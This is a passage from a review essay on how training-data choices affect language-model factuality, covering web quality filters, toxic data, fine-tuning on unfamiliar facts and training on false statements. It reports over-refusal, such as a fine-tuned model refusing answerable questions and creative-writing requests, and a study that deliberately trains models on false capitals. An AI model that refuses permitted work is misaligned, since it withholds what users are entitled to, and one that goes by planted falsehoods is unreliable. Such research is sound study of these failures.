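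| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

The labels did great harm when the prompt was only five tokens long. With longer prompts, three labels helped a little. All the models had nearly the same average loss on unlabelled text, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the difference.

To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues divide the prediction into two parts. If x is the text so far, y is what follows and j is the label, then

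p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) p(j | x).

The first factor is the probability of the continuation given the label, and the second is the probability of the label given the text. Training with labels gives the model practice at predicting the continuation but less at inferring the label, because the label is already provided. Probing results support this account. After five tokens, probes identified the grammar at about chance level in models trained with three or five labels, but did better in the model trained without labels.

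The persona hypothesis depends on a model inferring who wrote a text from its wording. Training with labels could weaken that inference, which the model would still need because people's questions are usually short and unlabelled. Labels might also interfere with learning to detect falsehood. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial corpus, the network learned to detect whether the first statement was true because that helped it predict the second. A label that already showed whether the document was true would make this unnecessary.

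Experiments on real text show a milder version of the problem. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with web addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points with five worked examples before each question, but by only 0.2 points without examples. Finishing training on plain text, as MeCo does, did not solve this. The MeCo model scored 46.2% without examples, half a point below ordinary training.

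## Removing bad text or keeping it so that the model can recognise it

Developers of large models usually score each page of a web crawl automatically and discard most of the pages, rather than training on the whole crawl and relying on labels to separate its sources. The scores do not measure accuracy. Even if they did, deletion might make the model worse at recognising the kinds of bad text removed, because it would have trained on few examples of them.

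### How a web filter scores a page

DCLM, the corpus that Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments with web addresses, is a well-documented example. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reduced them to 3.8 trillion in four steps:

1. A program extracts the readable text from each page's code.
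2. Simple rules remove pages that are not in English, repeat themselves too much or look like spam.
3. Another program removes duplicates.
4. A classifier scores the remaining pages, and the top 10% go into the corpus.

The classifier, fastText, treats a page as a collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. Li, Fang and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were web pages picked at random after the earlier cleaning. A page's score is the classifier's confidence that it belongs with the positive examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the score as measuring how closely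 a page resembles those examples.

This procedure does not check whether claims are true. "Bacteria cause ulcers and worries do not" contains the same words as "Worries cause ulcers and bacteria do not", and no label in the classifier's training data indicates which is right. Reddit votes reflect which answers readers like, and many of the random web pages are accurate.

The choice of positive examples also suggests that the filter doesn't work by selecting for accuracy. When Li, Fang and colleagues used Wikipedia for the positive examples, the resulting model scored 35.7 on 22 tasks, compared with 41.0 when they used the Reddit posts and machine-written answers, even though Wikipedia is presumably more accurate. The posts and answers may have helped because they look like benchmark questions.

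Changing a page's style can also raise its score. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They scored both versions with the classifier used to filter FineWeb-Edu, another large corpus, which rates educational value from 0 to 5. The average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from rejected to accepted at a threshold of 3. The average gains were larger with the two other classifiers they tried, though some rewrites probably altered the content as well as the style. A hoax rewritten as an encyclopaedia entry would probably score higher too.

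### The cost of checking every claim

A filter for accuracy would have to check the claims themselves. Suppose DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens contain one checkable claim per 40 tokens, or 95 billion claims. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 800,000 working years.

A language model could check the claims faster. If it read 1,000 tokens of evidence for each claim, it would process 95 trillion tokens, 25 times the size of the corpus. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 1.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to do this. That is roughly 14 times what Li, Fang and colleagues needed to train their main 7-billion-parameter model, but about 0.3% of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations estimated for the largest pretraining runs. A leading developer could therefore run this computation, if these assumptions are about right.

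The checker's errors would be harder to deal with. Suppose 5% of the claims are false and the checker correctly judges 95% of both true and false claims. It would catch about 4.5 billion false claims and wrongly reject about as many true ones, so half of the claims it deleted would be true. If the checker had learned popular mistakes from the same web pages, it would also tend to approve them.

### What filters achieve as training grows

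In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) investigated why quality filters improve benchmark scores. They trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected by classifiers trained on different positive examples. Stricter selection generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Beyond a certain strictness, however, most of the models became worse at predicting the classifiers' positive examples, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

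The reason lies in what the classifier computes. If p_HQ(x) is the probability of a page x among the high-quality examples and p_LQ(x) its probability in the ordinary web crawl, an ideal classifier gives the page the score

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

A page can score well by being unusual for the web, even if it is not typical of the good examples. Suppose page A has a probability of 4 units both among the good examples and on the web, while page B has 2 units among the good examples and 0.5 on the web. Page A is more typical of the good examples, but it scores 0.5 and page B scores 0.8. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter works mainly by removing pages that resemble the bulk of the web, which contains a lot of noise.

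Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. A model trained on cleaner text should predict dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text itself. Text with fewer scrambled documents mostly passed this test, but text with higher filter scores did not. They suggest that the filter scores reflect something closer to style or subject.

The benefit of filtering may also disappear as computing budgets grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models for many passes on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample did worse than most of the filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower prediction loss than all five. The full DCLM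 procedure keeps only 2.1% of the sample, so a model soon runs out of new text. Giving the DCLM version about ten times as much text did not reverse the result.

Larger samples required larger models or more passes over the data before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated that, for the whole 240 trillion tokens, this would take around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times as many as today's largest training runs use. This estimate extends far beyond their largest sample, which had 10 billion tokens.

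Large models also tolerated junk text. Adding twice as much text with the words of each document shuffled even helped a model with 330 million parameters, after enough training. But a shuffled page about France does not contradict an ordinary one. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough documents contained that error, but they did not train on such text.

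They argue instead that such text is rare. For questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, they found web pages that shared keywords with each question and had GPT-5 mini judge whether the pages supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the answer and 0.14 refuted it; in medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23. Few of these academic questions have popular wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence of how often pages refute the correct answer on topics such as vaccines or broken mirrors.

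Their theoretical model shows what a filter must do to improve accuracy. Let p be the share of relevant text that gives the correct answer. If a filter keeps a fraction a of the correct text and b of the incorrect text, the correct share becomes

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A filter raises the share of correct text only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the incorrect text than of the correct text. If 90% of the text is correct, a filter that keeps 2% of both kinds leaves the share at 90% and throws away most of the evidence. If it keeps 2% of the correct text and 1% of the incorrect text, the share rises to about 95%. A filter based on style should help with falsehoods on badly written pages, but much less with falsehoods in good prose.

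### Adding 4chan to the training text

Many developers also remove toxic text, meaning insults, threats and other abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing it makes toxicity harder to control later. They reasoned that a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, and changing one feature disturbs others.

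They measured this overlap, which they call entanglement, in a toy network. If the unit vector vᵢ is the direction of feature i, the feature's entanglement is the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j. A value of 0 means the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. The network had to fit 12 features, each a repeating sequence, into four dimensions. When some sequences were rare in the training data, their entanglement was higher than average, and it fell towards the average as they became more common.

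In the main experiment, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and added different amounts of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

They trained a probe on each of Olmo's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, to recognise toxic statements, but did not measure entanglement in this model. With 25% of the training text from 4chan, the probes' average accuracy was higher by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The increase is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and those heads matter for the next step.

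This step, called steering, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. Li, Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. They used prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and scored the output from 0 to 100 with an automatic toxicity rater. The loss is the model's error on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general abilities.

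| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean text | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean text | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
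| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The gain was large with DPO, at almost no extra loss, and slight with supervised fine-tuning.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength unfairly favours the one trained on 4chan data, because steering damaged it more. Comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model give similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model scores much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The evidence for the 4chan model is stronger with weak steering. At a loss of 2.65, it has a ToxiGen score of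 16.3 and about the same RTP score as the clean model has at a loss of 2.72.

The benefit of steering peaked when 4chan made up 10% of the text. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Li, Chen and colleagues expect the best share to depend on the size of the model and corpus, and advise developers to find it by experiment.

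### From toxicity to falsehood

Li, Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of unwanted text to future work. An argument for keeping false text in a corpus on the same grounds would need four premises:

1. A model represents a feature separately only if its training text offers enough contrast.
2. The experiments with 4chan show this for toxicity.
3. Falsehood is like toxicity in the relevant respects.
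4. A fault that a model represents well is easier to suppress.

There is some evidence that a model needs contrast between true and false text, as Ravfogel and colleagues' fully trained network did not learn to separate the two when its corpus contained no falsehoods. But web corpora do contain falsehoods, and quality filters leave the fluent ones in place, so an ordinary model's training text already provides a great deal of contrast. The need for contrast would justify adding false text only if the existing amount were too small, which nobody has shown.

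The toxicity results suggest that the benefit of keeping bad text is a matter of degree. The model trained only on C4 also had a usable toxic direction, since strong steering halved its ToxiGen score. Adding 4chan data improved the probes modestly and the results of most treatments by more. Both improvements come from one small model and one website, and 4chan has its own vocabulary and format, so some of the effect may come from learning the site's style.

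The argument is weakest where it compares falsehood to toxicity. A reader can usually recognise an insult from its wording, although ToxiGen also covers implicit abuse. But the wording of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" does not show that it is false, and a reader has to know that the capital is Canberra. A model also has to learn that fact before it can represent the sentence as false.

False text also interferes with learning the fact it contradicts. Every sentence that names Sydney as the capital of Australia makes that answer more probable, and Krestnikov's smallest model came to favour a consistent false answer once that answer formed the majority. Toxic text has no comparable effect on the knowledge needed to recognise it.

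Some false text, such as miracle-cure advertisements and conspiracy sites, is more like toxic text because it often has a recognisable style. A model could learn to treat such text as a group, as Olmo may have done with 4chan. The case for keeping bad text is therefore stronger for unreliable writers who can be identified by their style than for mistakes scattered through ordinary prose. It barely applies to the 1970 textbook, which was written sincerely and reads like a reliable source.

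Suppressing false statements also differs from suppressing abuse. Many polite sentences can replace an abusive one, but a model steered away from naming "Sydney" as Australia's capital still has to produce "Canberra" or "I don't know". This kind of steering was first proposed to make models more truthful, but it can only bring out answers that the model has learned.

A direct test would repeat the 4chan experiment with false text. It would add different amounts of accurate and inaccurate text written in the same style, then measure truthfulness before and after steering or fine-tuning. Krestnikov varied the share of wrong solutions but did not try to correct the models afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues did correct their models, but they varied only the amount of toxic text.

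### What a model cannot learn from missing text

The argument for removing bad text is that a model cannot repeat what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents relevant to biological weapons from the training data. The models largely lacked knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of other abilities, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore it.

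Deleting every copy of a hoax might likewise stop a model from volunteering it. But *Deep Ignorance* aimed to keep the model ignorant, while someone who asks about a hoax needs an answer. If a model has never read the claim that vaccines contain microchips, it has not read a rebuttal either. It may work out the right reply from what it knows about vaccines, or it may accept the premise of the question.

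The filter would also be harder to build. O'Brien and colleagues filtered by subject, flagging any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. Their strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those used in the main stage of pretraining. A keyword filter for a hoax would remove the articles that debunk it, because they use the same words. To keep these articles, the filter would have to recognise whether the writer endorses the claim.

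Filtering also does not protect a model from text it reads later. The filtered models could still use the biology removed from their training data when it appeared in the prompt. If the same is true of false claims, a model could accept a hoax from a pasted article or a search result because nothing in its training had taught it to recognise the hoax.

### Tagging instead of deleting

Developers can keep bad text without teaching a model to produce it by default if they tag the training text by quality. Unlike a source label, a quality tag rates the text itself. The developer can add the tag for good text to every later request, so users do not need to know about it.

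Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared tagging with deletion in models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line. For tagging, they put a good or bad marker before each one, trained on everything, and started with the good marker when generating text. For deletion, they dropped documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal.

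Korbak and colleagues studied three faults: toxicity, personal data such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Tagging bad text lowered the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting it was usually the second most effective way to remove the faults, and the most effective for code style. But for personal data and code, deletion moved the model's predictions further from those of a much stronger model than any other method did, which they took as a sign of lost ability. Models trained on tagged text largely matched ordinary ones on language tasks, but were worse at writing working code.

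Timing also mattered. For personal data, tagging throughout pretraining gave a fault score of 0.0013, while ordinary training on the first half of the text followed by feedback on the second half gave 0.0018 at best. Korbak and colleagues conclude that avoiding a fault from the start works better than learning it and then trying to unlearn it. Li, Chen and colleagues found that a model with more exposure to a fault was easier to correct. These results are compatible because the tagged models also read the bad text, with a marker separating it from the rest.

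Korbak and colleagues mention falsehood first among the faults that motivate their work, but they did not test it. A program can detect an email address or badly formatted code without using facts about the world, whereas tagging falsehoods would require the same claim checker as deleting them.

The checker's mistakes would do different damage under deletion and tagging. With the 95% accurate checker from the earlier estimate, deletion loses 4.5 billion true claims, while tagging keeps them in the corpus under the wrong marker. If the mistakes are independent, a fact stated twenty times gets the bad marker about once, which should do little harm. A fact stated only once and mistagged may become hard for the model to recall under the good marker, but the developer can still correct the tag later. Neither method works well when the checker labels a popular misconception as true. Deletion then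 removes the pages that correct it, and tagging puts the good marker on every page that repeats it.

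## Fine-tuning on verified facts or on what the model already believes

Checking every claim is far more practical for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because a fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand answers. A developer could base those answers on an encyclopaedia and be fairly sure they are correct. But correct answers can make a model less accurate if they state facts it did not learn in pretraining. Such answers train the model to give names or dates it has no basis for, and it may then do the same with other questions.

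### Correct but unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this suspicion, which several researchers had already voiced. (A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model.) They used short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

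They called a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct. It was highly known if the most probable answer was correct with all ten sets, maybe known if it was correct with only some of them, and weakly known if only sampled answers were correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples from each category. The table gives the percentage of test questions it answered correctly.

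| Fine-tuning examples | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Although every fine-tuning example was correct, the model trained on unknown facts answered 44% of the questions about highly known facts incorrectly. Training on partly known facts worked best because it improved the model's recall of other partly known facts.

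The model learned unknown facts slowly, so most of the harm came late. When Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown examples and stopped after five to ten passes, the unknown ones made almost no difference. Over longer training, accuracy closely followed the formula

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as fractions of the whole set. In a set that is half unknown, learning that half costs about four points. The harm also spread to kinds of question that the fine-tuning did not include. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took account of this work by aligning their fine-tuning examples with what the model knew from pretraining.

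Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model cannot work out the answer to an unfamiliar question, it can still lower its training loss by predicting the kind of answer such questions usually have. They call this a blind guess because it does not depend on the question.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's probabilities for B and C came to 50% each. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on detailed biographies of unfamiliar people will guess at a detailed biography when asked about someone else it doesn't know. The same process may help explain why training on correct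 trivia answers made Alpaca less truthful in Joshi and colleagues' control experiment.

### Learned guessing or interference

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in newer models but doubt that learned guessing is the main cause. They tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts it had known well before fine-tuning and that were not in the fine-tuning set. Its accuracy rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned new facts. When the fine-tuning set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

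They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented ones had names, but by no more than 4 when they had codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so guessing should have increased equally.

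Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference. The model represents each place as a vector, and the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are similar. An update that places Bergadena in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two vectors. Names that mixed real fragments with code fragments fell in between in both their similarity to real cities and the damage they caused.

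This does not refute Kang and colleagues, who studied blind guessing on questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues instead counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. The codes are also an imperfect test of guessing, since a model could learn to guess only about places with code-like names.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced interference without removing the unfamiliar facts by adding a penalty when the model's predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Correct but unfamiliar text is therefore harmful mainly under ordinary fine-tuning.

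### Reference text against the model's own output

Long answers are harder to curate than short ones because they mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning on the opening section of each person's Wikipedia article with fine-tuning on biographies the model generated itself, ten for each of 7,207 people.

A language model first splits each text into short claims, and a filter selects which to keep. The reference filter uses MiniCheck, a small model that estimates whether the Wikipedia article supports a claim. The belief filter uses a probe on the activations of the model being fine-tuned. Another language model merges the remaining claims into a paragraph. If none remain, the training answer becomes a refusal.

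One example is the answer that Mistral-7B, an open model, gives to "Tell me a bio of Barack Obama". Both filters keep its statements that he was born in Honolulu, studied law at Harvard and gave the keynote speech at the 2004 Democratic convention. The reference filter also keeps the claims that he defeated John McCain and pursued diplomacy with Iran and Cuba. The belief filter removes these claims, although they are true.

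The two filters differ more sharply on Karl Georg von Raumer, who is much less famous. The claims that only the belief filter accepted include that he was born in Germany, published books and died. Only the reference filter accepted that he was a geologist and a professor at Halle.

The belief filter removes more claims, which could give it an unfair advantage because length affects accuracy. Newman and colleagues therefore cut every version of a person's biography to the number of claims in the shortest version. They also added a control that kept the same number of claims, chosen at random from the model's own. The table shows how Mistral-7B then described 932 other people.

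| Fine-tuning text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Reference text, belief filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own output, random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own output, reference filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own output, belief filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Random selection did almost as well as reference text. Most of the improvement from 29.6% to 54.9% therefore probably comes from shorter answers and more refusals, which random selection also produces. Choosing claims with the reference filter added another 16 points, while choosing them with the belief filter added 23. The belief filter did better even though Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims in its training text.

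Filtering the reference text to remove claims that the probe rejected raised the result by 12 points, which suggests that training on unfamiliar facts had been harmful. The harm was clearer on plot summaries, where fine-tuning on reference text lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 47.4% to 25.8%.

However, the comparison may exaggerate the weakness of reference text. Newman and colleagues had one reference text per person and ten generated ones, so they trained on the reference text for ten times as many steps. Gekhman and colleagues had found that repeated training on unfamiliar facts causes the damage.

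### Fewer facts and vaguer ones

Training Mistral-7B on belief-filtered output made it more accurate, but also cut the number of supported claims per biography by more than half. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims for the original model, and about 8 supported and 2.5 unsupported claims after training. The trained model also refused to answer 29.3% of the time.

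The facts often lack detail, too. One output from the fine-tuned model reads "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Two annotators rated 100 of its biographies for detail, and only 37% received the top rating from both. The length control equalised the number of claims but not the amount of information in each, and the belief filter accepted shorter claims than the reference filter did. Some of the belief filter's seven-point advantage may therefore come from vagueness, which Newman and colleagues regard as a legitimate way to avoid errors.

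The method still depends on outside facts. To train the probe, Newman and colleagues used MiniCheck to label claims about another 250 people as supported or unsupported. This requires far fewer reference documents than checking all 7,207, but the probe learns to predict MiniCheck's labels, and MiniCheck also scores the final answers. In a separate test, MiniCheck agreed with human labels on 83% of claims. Llama 2's probe rejected every claim in the reference biographies, so the probe is also an imperfect measure of what the model believes.

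The belief filter had the highest average for all three models on biographies, plots and medical terms, though its lead on Llama 2's plot summaries was only 0.1 points. On short trivia answers, the reference filter was best by a small margin.

### Whether the improvement transfers

If fine-tuning teaches a model to recognise which facts it has already learned, the improvement should carry over to other subjects. After Mistral-7B was trained on belief-filtered plot summaries, 68.6% of its claims in biographies were supported, but it refused 44.5% of the time. Training on medical terms instead gave 56.8% on biographies, with hardly any refusals. Training on biographies raised its score on medical terms from 34.6% to 53.6%. Llama 2 did not always benefit, and after training on medical terms it scored slightly below its starting point on plots.

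Newman and colleagues did not control length or repeat the random selection in their tests across domains. In biographies, random selection alone had raised the score to 53.4%. The transfer could therefore come from the model learning to write less. The belief filter's advantage over the reference filter was also usually small.

### Confident errors

Selecting text that matches what a model already believes seems likely to entrench its errors. A model that had read only medical textbooks from 1970 would reliably recall that stress causes ulcers, and a filter for familiar claims would pass the mistake. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives this objection some support. It found that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, and that errors based on strong but false associations produce activations much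 like those of correct recall. Newman and colleagues' filter also accepted the false claim that George Washington's mother remarried.

Newman and colleagues can partly answer this. Their probe learns from external labels, so it can reject claims that the model readily writes, whereas an earlier method, *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, has the model judge its own answers using only its internal knowledge. The proportion of errors about new people also fell, even though the training text contained errors. But a lower overall error rate doesn't show that particular mistakes became less common. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B wrote that Nicolas Sarkozy was president of France from 2007 to 2012, then that he won the presidency in 2002.

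A safer method is to start with answers from people and remove what the model cannot recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this with crowd-sourced answers. For each factual claim, they asked the base model five questions, twice each, and kept the claim if at least two of the questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. The table shows how Qwen 3 4B described 500 people after different kinds of fine-tuning.

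| Fine-tuning text | Claims supported | Supported claims, total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Own answers, unchecked | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human answers, recalled claims only | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Training on the model's own answers without checking them did not help, so the benefit in Newman and colleagues' experiment probably came from the filters and the shorter texts. Keeping only recalled claims produced the most accurate biographies, but the model refused to write one for half of the people.

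This method can't add errors that weren't in the human answers, but it does little to correct errors the model already makes. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the score was 55.5% after fine-tuning on recalled claims and 54.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Matching training text to a model's knowledge seems to reduce invented details much more than it reduces popular misconceptions.

### Teaching a model to say it does not know

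A developer can also keep the unfamiliar questions but change their answers to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this, their model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Training for longer also stopped reducing the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

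Training examples that teach a model to refuse must pair the refusals with questions unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues trained one model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and another to say it just as often, but to randomly chosen questions. Only the first refused more often as new questions became less familiar.

Becker and colleagues found something similar with longer answers. They put the same 302 refusals into three training sets and varied the other answers. When the model could recall all the factual claims in those other answers, it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It refused 13 when half the claims were beyond its knowledge, and 4 when all of them were. Training on answers that state unfamiliar facts apparently cancels the effect of training on refusals.

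A model can also learn to refuse too readily. In one test, Qwen 3 4B refused 79% of questions about nonexistent things after fine-tuning on recalled claims, up from 51%. But 37% of its refusals in that test were of questions that had answers. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

Reinforcement learning lets a developer set the point at which a model should stop answering. Suppose a correct answer earns r, a wrong one costs w and a refusal earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability p of being right satisfies

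pr − (1 − p)w > 0, or p > w / (r + w).

Kang and colleagues used r = 2 and w = 3 in one experiment, which puts the threshold at 60%, and their model learned to refuse unfamiliar questions. When they penalized refusals as much as errors, the model guessed. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that usual training has the same flaw, because it gives no reward for refusing but may reward a guess. It also warns that refusals taught through training can be fragile.

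Models can learn to give more accurate long answers without refusing to answer. Kang and colleagues trained a model to write biographies by rewarding each true claim and penalising each false one, using a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar claims. The share of claims that were true rose from 47% to 64%, and the model stated at least as many true ones as before.

Some models already use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but they answer even when it is fairly low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, without instructions about when to refuse, generally answered unless its confidence was below 38.6%. By the formula above, that threshold would suit a setting in which the penalty for an error is only about 0.63 times the reward for a correct answer. A patient asking about a drug dose would want a much higher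 threshold.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) continues the work on better thresholds by building its fine-tuning set from the model's internal beliefs, with the aim of reducing both needless refusals and false answers. It also describes methods that train a model to label each answer "sure" or "unsure", so users can reject doubtful answers themselves. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing methods do not distinguish gaps in a model's knowledge from ambiguity in the question, so a user who gets the reply "I don't know" can't tell whether to consult another source or rephrase the question.

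## What training on false statements does to a model

Training a model on false statements about facts it has already learned can harm it in two ways. The model may start to repeat the statements and then make bad decisions based on them. Or it may learn to assert them while its internal representations still favour the truth, which some researchers think can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. If its internal representations come to favour the falsehood completely, the first harm occurs but the second may not, so the two need separate tests.

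### False capitals in answers and in decisions

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured the first harm by continuing to train eight existing models on text containing false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For each model, they also trained a control on the same text with the true capitals, because extra training can change a model even when the text is correct.

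Their direct test compared the probabilities the model gave to the true and false capitals as endings to simple sentences. They also tested decisions with a game in which a program uses the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions to try to pick a country's capital from eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. One question might be whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The correct answers would be different for each city if it were the capital, and the program picks the city whose correct answers are closest to the model's.

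Any two patterns differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer cannot change the result. The false capital beats the true one only if the model answers at least three of those four questions as if the false capital were correct, or two if the tie-break favors it.

The table gives percentages. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital picked in game, truthful training | False capital picked in game, false training | True capital picked in game, truthful training | True capital picked in game, false training |
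|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

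After training on false statements, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, this training raised the rate at which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

In the smallest model, the effect was weaker on a different kind of question. The model chose the false capital 94.5% of the time when ranking all eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the true capital from the false one, it favoured the false one on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. The training sentences had the same form as the direct test, so the model may have learned to complete a sentence without learning to use the fact in other questions.

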